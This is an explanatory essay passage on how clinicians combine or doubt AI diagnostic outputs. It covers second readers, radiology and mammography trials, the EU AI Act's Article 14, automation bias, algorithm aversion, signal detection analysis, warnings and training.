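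A physician and an AI system can also agree on a wrong diagnosis. Jongsma and Sand argue in *Agree to disagree* that the burden of proof is symmetrical, so a physician has to justify a diagnosis even when the system shares it.

The problem appears in the middle row of the table at the start, where the second judge repeats half of the aid's errors. If that judge is the physician, the rule calls for another physician in 100 cases. It misses the 2.5 ill patients whom both clear and the 47.5 healthy patients whom both flag.

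The hospital can treat the two kinds of agreement differently without asking for a third opinion on everyone, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. Only 0.3% of the patients whom both have cleared are ill, so a third reader would have to review over 300 of them, on average, to find one who is. More than half of the 90 patients with two alarms are healthy, so a further test is probably worthwhile for that group even though the two opinions agree. Kempt and Nagel's rule would work better if it also took account of how often each kind of agreement is wrong.

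#### Whether the more reliable party should prevail

A rival view is that if the system is more reliable than the physician, its diagnosis should prevail and nobody else needs to be involved. This is the preemptionism that Lange rejects, applied to disagreements.

Suppose the physician is right in 80% of cases and the system in 90%, with independent errors. They will disagree in 260 of 1,000 cases, and the system will be right in 180 of those (69%). A second physician who is also independently right 80% of the time would settle 208 of them correctly, so consulting her is better. But if the system is right in 95% of cases, it will be right in 190 of 230 disagreements, while the second physician will be right in only 184. The two options break even when the system's accuracy is about 94%. Above that, a hospital that asks another physician to break the tie will do slightly worse than one that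 follows the system.

The calculation probably overstates the second physician's accuracy in disputed cases. She had much the same training as the first, so she may well share his errors, and disputed cases are likely to be harder than average. If she is right in only 65% of them, following the 90% system is already better.

It is also unfair to the physician because it only lets her vote, when she could also examine the patient, ask her colleague for his reasons or order a test. She may also know a fact about this patient that the system lacks, even if the system is more reliable on average. The rule of disagreement therefore makes most sense when the system is not much more reliable than the physicians, or when they have information it doesn't. If neither is true, the physician needs a good reason to keep resisting the system.

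### How radiologists combine an AI prediction with their own opinion

A radiologist who disagrees with a system can combine its opinion with her own rather than choose between them, and in principle do better than either alone. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well radiologists do this.

In one experiment, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays from Stanford's hospital system. They saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's estimate, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The researchers compared their answers with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

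The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its estimates with theirs would have been more accurate than 86%. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own came 18% closer to the AI's but were no more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI never used, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

The average combined gains from cases where the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent with losses from cases where it was unsure. Extra information can't make a perfectly rational person's decisions worse on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the two opinions badly.

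#### Two errors

To find out what went wrong, the researchers fitted this equation to the radiologists' estimates:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds).

The strength of the AI's evidence is the number by which it should multiply the odds. An ideal reasoner gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (*b*) and her own (*d*), and counts only what the AI adds to what she already knows. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. The researchers call this *automation neglect*.

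The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist notices a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4 (20%). If the AI's estimate were independent, it would multiply those odds by 4, and she should move to 50%. With the weights above, she moves only to about 30%. But if the AI has only detected the same shadow, its estimate adds no information and she should stay at 20%, so her 30% is too high even though she gives the AI too little weight.

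The AI's estimate can push a clinician in the wrong direction. Suppose she sees what looks like a clear sign of disease, and the AI estimates a 30% chance that the patient has it. This should make her less sure, because the estimate should have been much higher if the sign were as clear as she thinks. But she may take it as support, because 30% is well above the average patient's risk.

The researchers grouped the readings by what happens when someone treats the AI's evidence as independent. They measured error as the distance between the radiologist's estimate and the experts' verdict, which was coded as 0 or 1. Error averaged 0.22 overall.

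| Treated as independent, the AI's evidence seems | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No stronger than it really is | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Stronger than it really is | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| To point the opposite way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes almost exactly cancel out, which fits the finding that the AI made no difference on average.

#### What to do about them

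Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it is best to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate. Some of the data on the two errors came from radiologists who judged each X-ray first without the AI's estimate and then with it. A physician who judges a case first on her own has an independent opinion, but she may still revise it badly when she sees the estimate. If a hospital following the rule of disagreement calls in a second physician, it should probably show her the case without the system's conclusion, or she may make the same errors.

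The study is limited because it used an academic AI model from 2019 and relied on the experts' verdict, which could be wrong. The main results did hold when the researchers defined that verdict in other ways. The average also hides variation among the radiologists, 48% of whom did better with the AI.

According to Agarwal and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that experience and unaided accuracy don't reliably predict who benefits from AI assistance. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) found larger gains among radiologists who had a more realistic idea of their own accuracy. That makes sense, because people need to know how often they are wrong to sensibly weigh a system's opinion against their own.

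### Using an AI score to decide who gets two readers

Hospitals can also use an AI's output to decide which cases need a second person. The main test of this is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score, and only those with high scores went to two radiologists. About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to one radiologist, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

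The table also includes detection rates from another review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which reports that the AI reduced the reading workload by 44.2%.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
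| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would rise when most mammograms had only one human reader. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept any increase below 20%, so the AI met their standard, but the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. With about 53,000 women in each group, AI-supported reading found roughly 74 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or some may never have caused harm. Sensitivity would rise in either case, because it is the share of known cancers that screening found.

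#### What the trial shows about doubt

MASAI is good evidence that a hospital can safely stop getting a second opinion on every case if it has a good way to choose which cases still need one. Giving every case a second reader treats all first readings as equally doubtful. Using a score to decide which cases got a second reader did at least as well with much less work.

However, the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from using AI to choose which mammograms got a second reading. According to Lund University's account, the AI also marked suspicious areas on the mammograms for the radiologists. Those marks alone might have produced most of the extra detection. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a group in which radiologists saw the marks but the hospital chose cases for second readings at random.

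The radiologists' opinions also weren't independent of the AI's, since they could see its marks while they worked. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, couldn't see the AI's results, and that a high AI score sent a mammogram to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had picked it out. An AI and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with a confidence interval from 0% to 9%. As an independent second opinion, the AI was therefore about as useful as another radiologist.

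Neither trial measured whether radiologists were wary of the AI, or whether the wary ones caught more of its mistakes. MASAI doesn't contradict Agarwal and colleagues, because it tested a whole way of organising screening, which can work well even if individual radiologists combine opinions imperfectly.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act includes some of these ideas. It covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including certain systems used in employment, education and law enforcement. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much.

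Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since people can know about a bias and still have it. It also addresses only over-reliance. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI too little weight on average, so a reminder about automation bias might have made this worse. The duty to ensure that people can interpret the output correctly may be more useful, because it could include explaining how far the system's evidence overlaps with their own.

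Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The exception is significant because a false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty.

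The second check is again more useful when the two checkers' errors are independent. Suppose the software produces 20 false matches and each checker wrongly confirms 20% of them. One checker lets 4 through. A second checker with independent errors reduces that to 0.8 on average, but one who repeats half of the first checker's errors reduces it only to 2. The Act requires separate checks, but both checkers know that the software has declared a match. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also allows both checkers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. An agency that wanted more independent checks could show each checker several similar faces and ask which one, if any, is the person in question.

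None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

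## Getting people to doubt at the right moments

Second readers and further tests help only if someone asks for them in the right cases, but people often doubt the wrong outputs. Some people follow mistaken outputs because of automation bias. Others show *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a system after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still outperforms the alternative.

### Automation bias

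*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the system up. The first 10 suggestions were all right, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

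| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got over half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The harm is probably smaller than the gap between the columns, because correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column. The radiologists also had some reason to trust the system. If it had been wrong 30% of the time from the start, as it was later, its chance of getting the first 10 right would have been only about 3%.

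To measure the harm from wrong advice directly, researchers need to know how people perform without advice. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate than no advice in a simulation with 223 health professionals.

The harm can also continue after people stop using the system. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, 100 people classified images with help from a biased AI while 99 others worked alone. The first group made more mistakes, both with the AI and after the researchers took it away.

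Professionals catch many errors in some settings. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model. General cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists who oversaw the model mostly caught them, and made fewer errors overall with its help. Some of the hallucinations were easy to check, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. The 6.5% excludes any that the cardiologists didn't notice.

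### Algorithm aversion

Suppose the scan aid is right for 90% of patients and a radiologist working alone is right for 80%. If she gives up the aid after one obvious miss, she will make about 100 more mistakes over the next 1,000 patients than if she had kept following it.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) describe the danger that a bad first impression makes people too reluctant to use AI, citing a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues. They also cite later studies in which people who saw an AI fail from the start followed its advice less. Early failures are evidence that a system is poor, so relying on it less is aversion only when people cut back by more than the errors justify.

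Newer evidence suggests that people don't always react this way. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, a 2025 study by Peters and Scharlau, participants received a long run of bad advice. Once the advice improved, they seemed to use it about as much as before.

### Vices of distrust

People can also reject good sources because of their character. Carter and Meehan (2024), in *Vices of Distrust*, describe five traits that lead people to suspect more risk than there is. The paper is mainly about people who reject reliable information online, but each trait has a plausible parallel in a hospital.

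| Vice | Carter and Meehan's example | A parallel with the scan aid |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-mindedness, or wanting a settled answer too much | A gun-rights supporter blames video games for gun accidents and dismisses a study that contradicts him | A radiologist who has settled on a diagnosis dismisses an alarm as a glitch |
| Emulousness, or a spirit of rivalry | New England Patriots fans reject a report that their team deflated its footballs | A physician who fears that the aid will replace him notices only its failures |
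| Arrogance | An official at Chernobyl rejects reports that the reactor's core has exploded | A radiologist rejects an alarm because it implies that she missed a tumour |
| Capitulation, or giving up too easily | Someone who meets conflicting claims about vaccines decides that nobody knows whether they work | A physician who meets conflicting studies decides that no aid is reliable |
| Negligence | Someone distrusts a vaccine without looking into its safety | A physician distrusts the aid without reading the hospital's audit |

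The distinctions are useful because each vice needs a different remedy. A clear summary of the audit might persuade the negligent physician, but it would probably have little effect on the arrogant radiologist. She might do better if the aid's alarms appeared before she committed to a view in front of colleagues.

However, negligence and capitulation could produce automation bias as easily as aversion, so they don't seem to be vices of distrust in particular. A physician who doesn't bother to read the audit saves as much effort by accepting every output as by rejecting every one.

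Blaming someone's character before finding out why they are distrustful is also risky. The philosophical paper *Skepticism* argues that distrust can be a virtue under oppression, although it can also make people verify too much and leave them exhausted and cut off from people they could trust. A patient whose community has often received worse care may distrust a new aid because of that history. A hospital that called her distrust a vice would miss a good reason to test the aid on patients like her.

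### Telling better judgment from more suspicion

If a warning leads people to reject more wrong outputs, it may have made them better at spotting errors or more likely to reject any output, right or wrong. Researchers can separate these effects with *signal detection theory*.

Suppose the radiologist feels some suspicion of each output, and more, on average, of wrong outputs than of right ones. She rejects an output when her suspicion passes a threshold. The measure *d′* ("d-prime") is the difference between her average suspicion of wrong outputs and of right ones, in standard deviations. It is zero if she can't tell them apart. The *response criterion*, *c*, gives the position of her threshold, and a lower *c* means she rejects outputs more readily.

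If *H* is the share of wrong outputs she rejects and *F* is the share of right outputs she rejects, then

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and *c* = −½ × (z(*H*) + z(*F*)).

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28. The formulas assume that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong outputs.

In the running example, the aid is wrong for 100 of 1,000 patients. The table shows how the radiologist might respond to a warning that only makes her more suspicious, or to training that teaches her what the aid's errors look like.

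| | Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | Right outputs rejected (of 900) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50 | 90 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| After the warning | 67 | 180 | 1.28 | 0.20 |
| After the training | 67 | 90 | 1.72 | 0.42 |

The warning makes her reject another 90 right outputs without making her any better, as measured by *d′*, at telling which outputs are wrong. A study that counted only wrong outputs would miss this and find the warning and the training equally good.

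Even the trained radiologist makes 123 mistakes (33 wrong outputs accepted and 90 right ones rejected), while someone who always followed the aid would make 100. Her threshold for rejecting outputs is too low for a system that is right 90% of the time, unless accepting a wrong output is worse than rejecting a right one. With a *d′* of 1.28, the fewest mistakes she could make is 94, by rejecting only about 14 wrong outputs and 8 right ones. A person who is moderately good at spotting errors therefore gains little by overruling a system that is usually right. She can gain much more by checking the outputs she doubts instead of rejecting them.

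### An experiment on telling people to be sceptical

Peters and Scharlau used signal detection to test whether telling people to be sceptical helps them when they get bad advice. They ran four experiments with 131 participants, 61 in a laboratory and 70 online. In two experiments, people sorted coloured shapes into two types using rules they had to work out from examples. In the other two, they judged whether images were real photographs or AI-generated.

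Each participant classified 216 images alone. In a second session, they classified the same kind of images with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had generated the advice themselves to control its quality. It was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over three blocks of 24 images, before returning to 90% for the last 72. The best performers earned a bonus, so participants had a small financial incentive to avoid mistakes.

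Before the second session, one group read that the AI was very good but might make some errors, and that they should use its classifications. The other group also read that some errors could be obvious, that intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The researchers used *d′* to measure how well people told the two kinds of image apart. They defined the gain from advice as *d′* with advice minus *d′* without it.

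| | Told to be sceptical | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from advice overall | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Gain when the advice was right | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Gain when the advice was wrong | −0.64 | −0.68 |
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 86% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 44% | 46% |

The instruction made almost no difference to the overall gain, which was slightly lower with it than without it. The ranges of plausible values overlap heavily (0.78 to 0.93 with the instruction and 0.82 to 0.95 without). Sceptical participants gained slightly less from right advice. They may also have lost slightly less from wrong advice, but that difference was not distinguishable from zero. The instruction seemed to help in only one of the four experiments, the laboratory version with shapes.

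We can also apply signal detection to decisions to accept or reject the advice. Based on the pooled acceptance counts, *d′* for spotting wrong advice is about 1.19 with the instruction and 1.17 without it, and *c* is 0.45 with it and 0.49 without. The sceptical group was therefore very slightly readier to reject advice and hardly any better at choosing which advice to reject.

By the same counts, participants were right about 66% of the time alone and 79% of the time with advice. The advice was right 80% of the time, so they would have done about as well by following it blindly. When the advice was wrong, they were right 55% of the time, compared with 67% when they had judged the same images earlier. This drop directly measures automation bias because it compares people with their own unaided performance.

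Peters and Scharlau expected participants to get better at using the advice after encountering so many errors. Instead, *d′* fell from 2.0 to about 1.3 or 1.4 while the advice was bad and then returned to 2.0. Participants had neither learned to spot the errors nor become averse to the advice.

#### Whether trust rose or fell

Participants also rated their trust and distrust five times during the second session. The paper's abstract reports that trust increased and distrust decreased after the advice got worse, but its discussion reports the opposite. Peters says in his dissertation that trust fell and distrust rose, and TRR 318 quotes him as saying that participants trusted the AI "less and less".

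According to the paper's results section, trust fell, but the signs of the published coefficients, combined with the paper's weights for comparing the five ratings, imply that it rose. A fall is much more plausible and is what the researchers predicted, but the direction will remain unclear until they publish a correction or someone reanalyses the public data.

#### Why the instruction may have failed

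Peters suggests in his dissertation that participants' experience with the advice may have influenced them more than anything they read beforehand. He recommends testing repeated instructions, given either at random or just before an error. The two groups' instructions were also fairly similar, since both mentioned that the AI could make errors.

Another likely reason is that participants lacked the skill to act on their scepticism. Someone who can't tell a generated face from a real one doesn't know which advice to reject, however wary she is. The participants were not experts and had little at stake, so a similar instruction might work better on radiologists.

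Differences between individuals fit this explanation. Participants who reported more distrust lost less from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.32) but also gained less from right advice (−0.26), as we would expect if distrustful people mostly had lower thresholds for rejecting advice. Distrust ratings predicted acceptance of advice less well than trust ratings did (−0.26 against 0.37), which gives little support to measuring distrust separately. But each rating came from a single question, and some participants may have answered the distrust question by reversing their trust rating.

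### Warnings and disclaimers

Warnings worked better in the three experiments by Vicente and Matute. Participants imagined they were clinicians and classified tissue samples as healthy or diseased by whether dark or light cells were more common. A fictitious AI helped with the first 60 samples and made systematic errors. Participants then classified another 25 samples alone.

In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others read, equivalently, that it was right 80% of the time. Those who read the first statement were less likely to follow wrong suggestions or pick up the AI's bias. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased also reduced how much bias people picked up. In the third, people who used the AI with the warning still made more errors than people who worked without an AI.

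The warning seems to have protected participants' own judgment of the samples, since it also helped in the last 25, where they had no advice to reject. A lower threshold alone could explain why they accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but it can't easily explain this later benefit.

These warnings may have worked where Peters and Scharlau's instruction did not because the task was easier. People could classify the tissue samples well without help, so the AI's errors were easy to notice. A warning could prompt them to use that ability, but it couldn't do the same for Peters and Scharlau's participants, who were right about only two thirds of the images on their own. If this explanation is right, a warning should help a radiologist with errors she can recognise but do little about tumours too faint for her to see.

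The wording of a warning may matter less than the first experiment suggests. Vicente and Matute discuss work by Kim and Song, who told people either that an AI had a 20% error rate or that it had 80% accuracy. Compared with giving no figure, both statements reduced people's trust in the AI and their acceptance of its recommendations, with similar effects. But an overall drop in acceptance doesn't show that people doubted the right recommendations.

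Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Peters and Scharlau cite a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues in which disclaimers that stayed visible throughout the interaction reduced over-reliance. They also cite Metzger and colleagues, who found that a disclaimer shown beforehand did not change people's attitudes to a chatbot's answers. This suggests that timing matters, although the studies also differed in other ways.

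A notice that never changes appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so its presence doesn't indicate which ones to doubt. It can raise a user's *d′* only by prompting her to use knowledge or sources she already has. A notice that appears mainly beside answers that are likely to be wrong would itself help her tell right answers from wrong ones, but the system would need some way to identify those answers.

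Links to sources come closer to making people doubt at the right moments. In the experiment on the imaginary model Theta, which used questions most people get wrong, *d′* for spotting wrong answers rose from −0.33 with a bare answer to 0.15 with sources. People got better at telling wrong answers from right ones, an improvement that the warnings in the other studies have not clearly produced, but 0.15 is still very low.

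### Judging before seeing the output

Another measure is to make people commit to an answer before they see the system's, as under Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement. This gives them an independent opinion, but they may still give up a correct answer too easily.

In the experiment by Peters and Scharlau, participants had classified the images without advice in an earlier session. They switched answers about 34% of the time in both groups when wrong advice contradicted a correct earlier answer, and about 74% of the time when right advice contradicted a wrong one. They may not have remembered their earlier answers, since the sessions were at least a day apart, so a first judgment made immediately before the advice could protect better against wrong advice.

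Making their own diagnosis first didn't protect physicians from a language model's biased responses in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*. The physicians tried to diagnose rare blood diseases, then tried again after seeing the model's response. When the response was biased, their answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning before a third attempt didn't reduce the effect. The size of the effect is very uncertain (odds ratio 46, confidence interval 6 to almost 5,900).

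The physicians also tended to rate the biased responses as neutral or poor, so many of them had probably noticed that something was wrong. But noticing a problem isn't enough to diagnose a rare disease correctly. To find out whether the first attempt protected these physicians, researchers would need to compare them with others who saw the model's response straight away.

### Feedback and planted errors

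To learn what errors look like, people need to find out which outputs were wrong. Peters and Scharlau gave feedback only during practice with the shapes, which may be why participants learned so little from dozens of wrong suggestions. Warning people in general terms that a system makes errors is less useful. Vicente and Matute note that such warnings may lead users to verify the system's suggestions more, but that research hasn't clearly shown that this protects their decisions.

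Radiologists rarely get quick feedback, because a missed tumour may take years to be discovered. A hospital could give them faster feedback by planting errors. For example, it could mix 50 old scans, each with a known diagnosis and a deliberately wrong AI output, into the next 1,000 real scans, then tell the radiologist which errors she accepted before anyone acted on them. The hospital could also estimate the share of wrong outputs she rejects. If she caught half of the 50, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way.

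Planted errors could also make the radiologist distrust the aid too much. If the aid is wrong for 100 of the 1,000 real patients, she will see 150 errors in 1,050 outputs, or 14% instead of 10%, and may reject more correct outputs as a result. The hospital can reduce this risk by telling her the aid's true error rate. It should also choose planted errors that resemble the aid's real ones, since practice on absurd errors won't help her recognise subtle ones.

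The order of the errors probably matters too. The studies of first impressions suggest that people who see several errors in their first week may follow the system less from then on. But when Dratsch and colleagues started radiologists with only correct suggestions, the radiologists later accepted most of the wrong ones. A hospital introducing a new aid could reasonably mix right and wrong outputs from the first day, in roughly the proportions staff will see later.

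### Training

Training could help people judge when to trust a system and when to doubt it by teaching them when it is likely to fail. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue that people can trust AI appropriately only if they have a reasonably accurate idea of how it works. They propose that pupils sort animal cards by hand, draw the sorting rules as a decision tree and then program them. At each stage, pupils use an existing version, modify it and then create their own.

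Most current teaching seems to stop well short of this. Haritz and colleagues cite a review of 126 school activities on machine learning, in which almost 60% of the entries on supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) involved only using a system whose workings were hidden, pressing buttons or deploying a ready-made model. Only two of the tasks were really open-ended. Pupils who have only pressed buttons have little basis for predicting when a system will fail.

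The proposal is an argument about teaching, and it would take a trial to show whether pupils taught this way rely on AI more sensibly. Understanding a small decision tree may also not help much with a chatbot, whose errors follow no rules that a user can read. Haritz and colleagues cite evidence that AI literacy tends to reduce trust in systems whose workings are hidden, but that reduction by itself could just be another lower threshold for doubt.

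Some indirect evidence from medicine supports training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation study, notes that other recent work suggests physicians may benefit more from language models when they receive AI-literacy training or use the model in a collaborative routine. Better diagnoses don't show whether the physicians got better at spotting the model's errors, since they could also have learned to ask it better questions or to accept more of its right answers. A trial could separate these explanations by giving trained and untrained physicians the same mixture of right and wrong outputs and comparing their *d′* and *c*.
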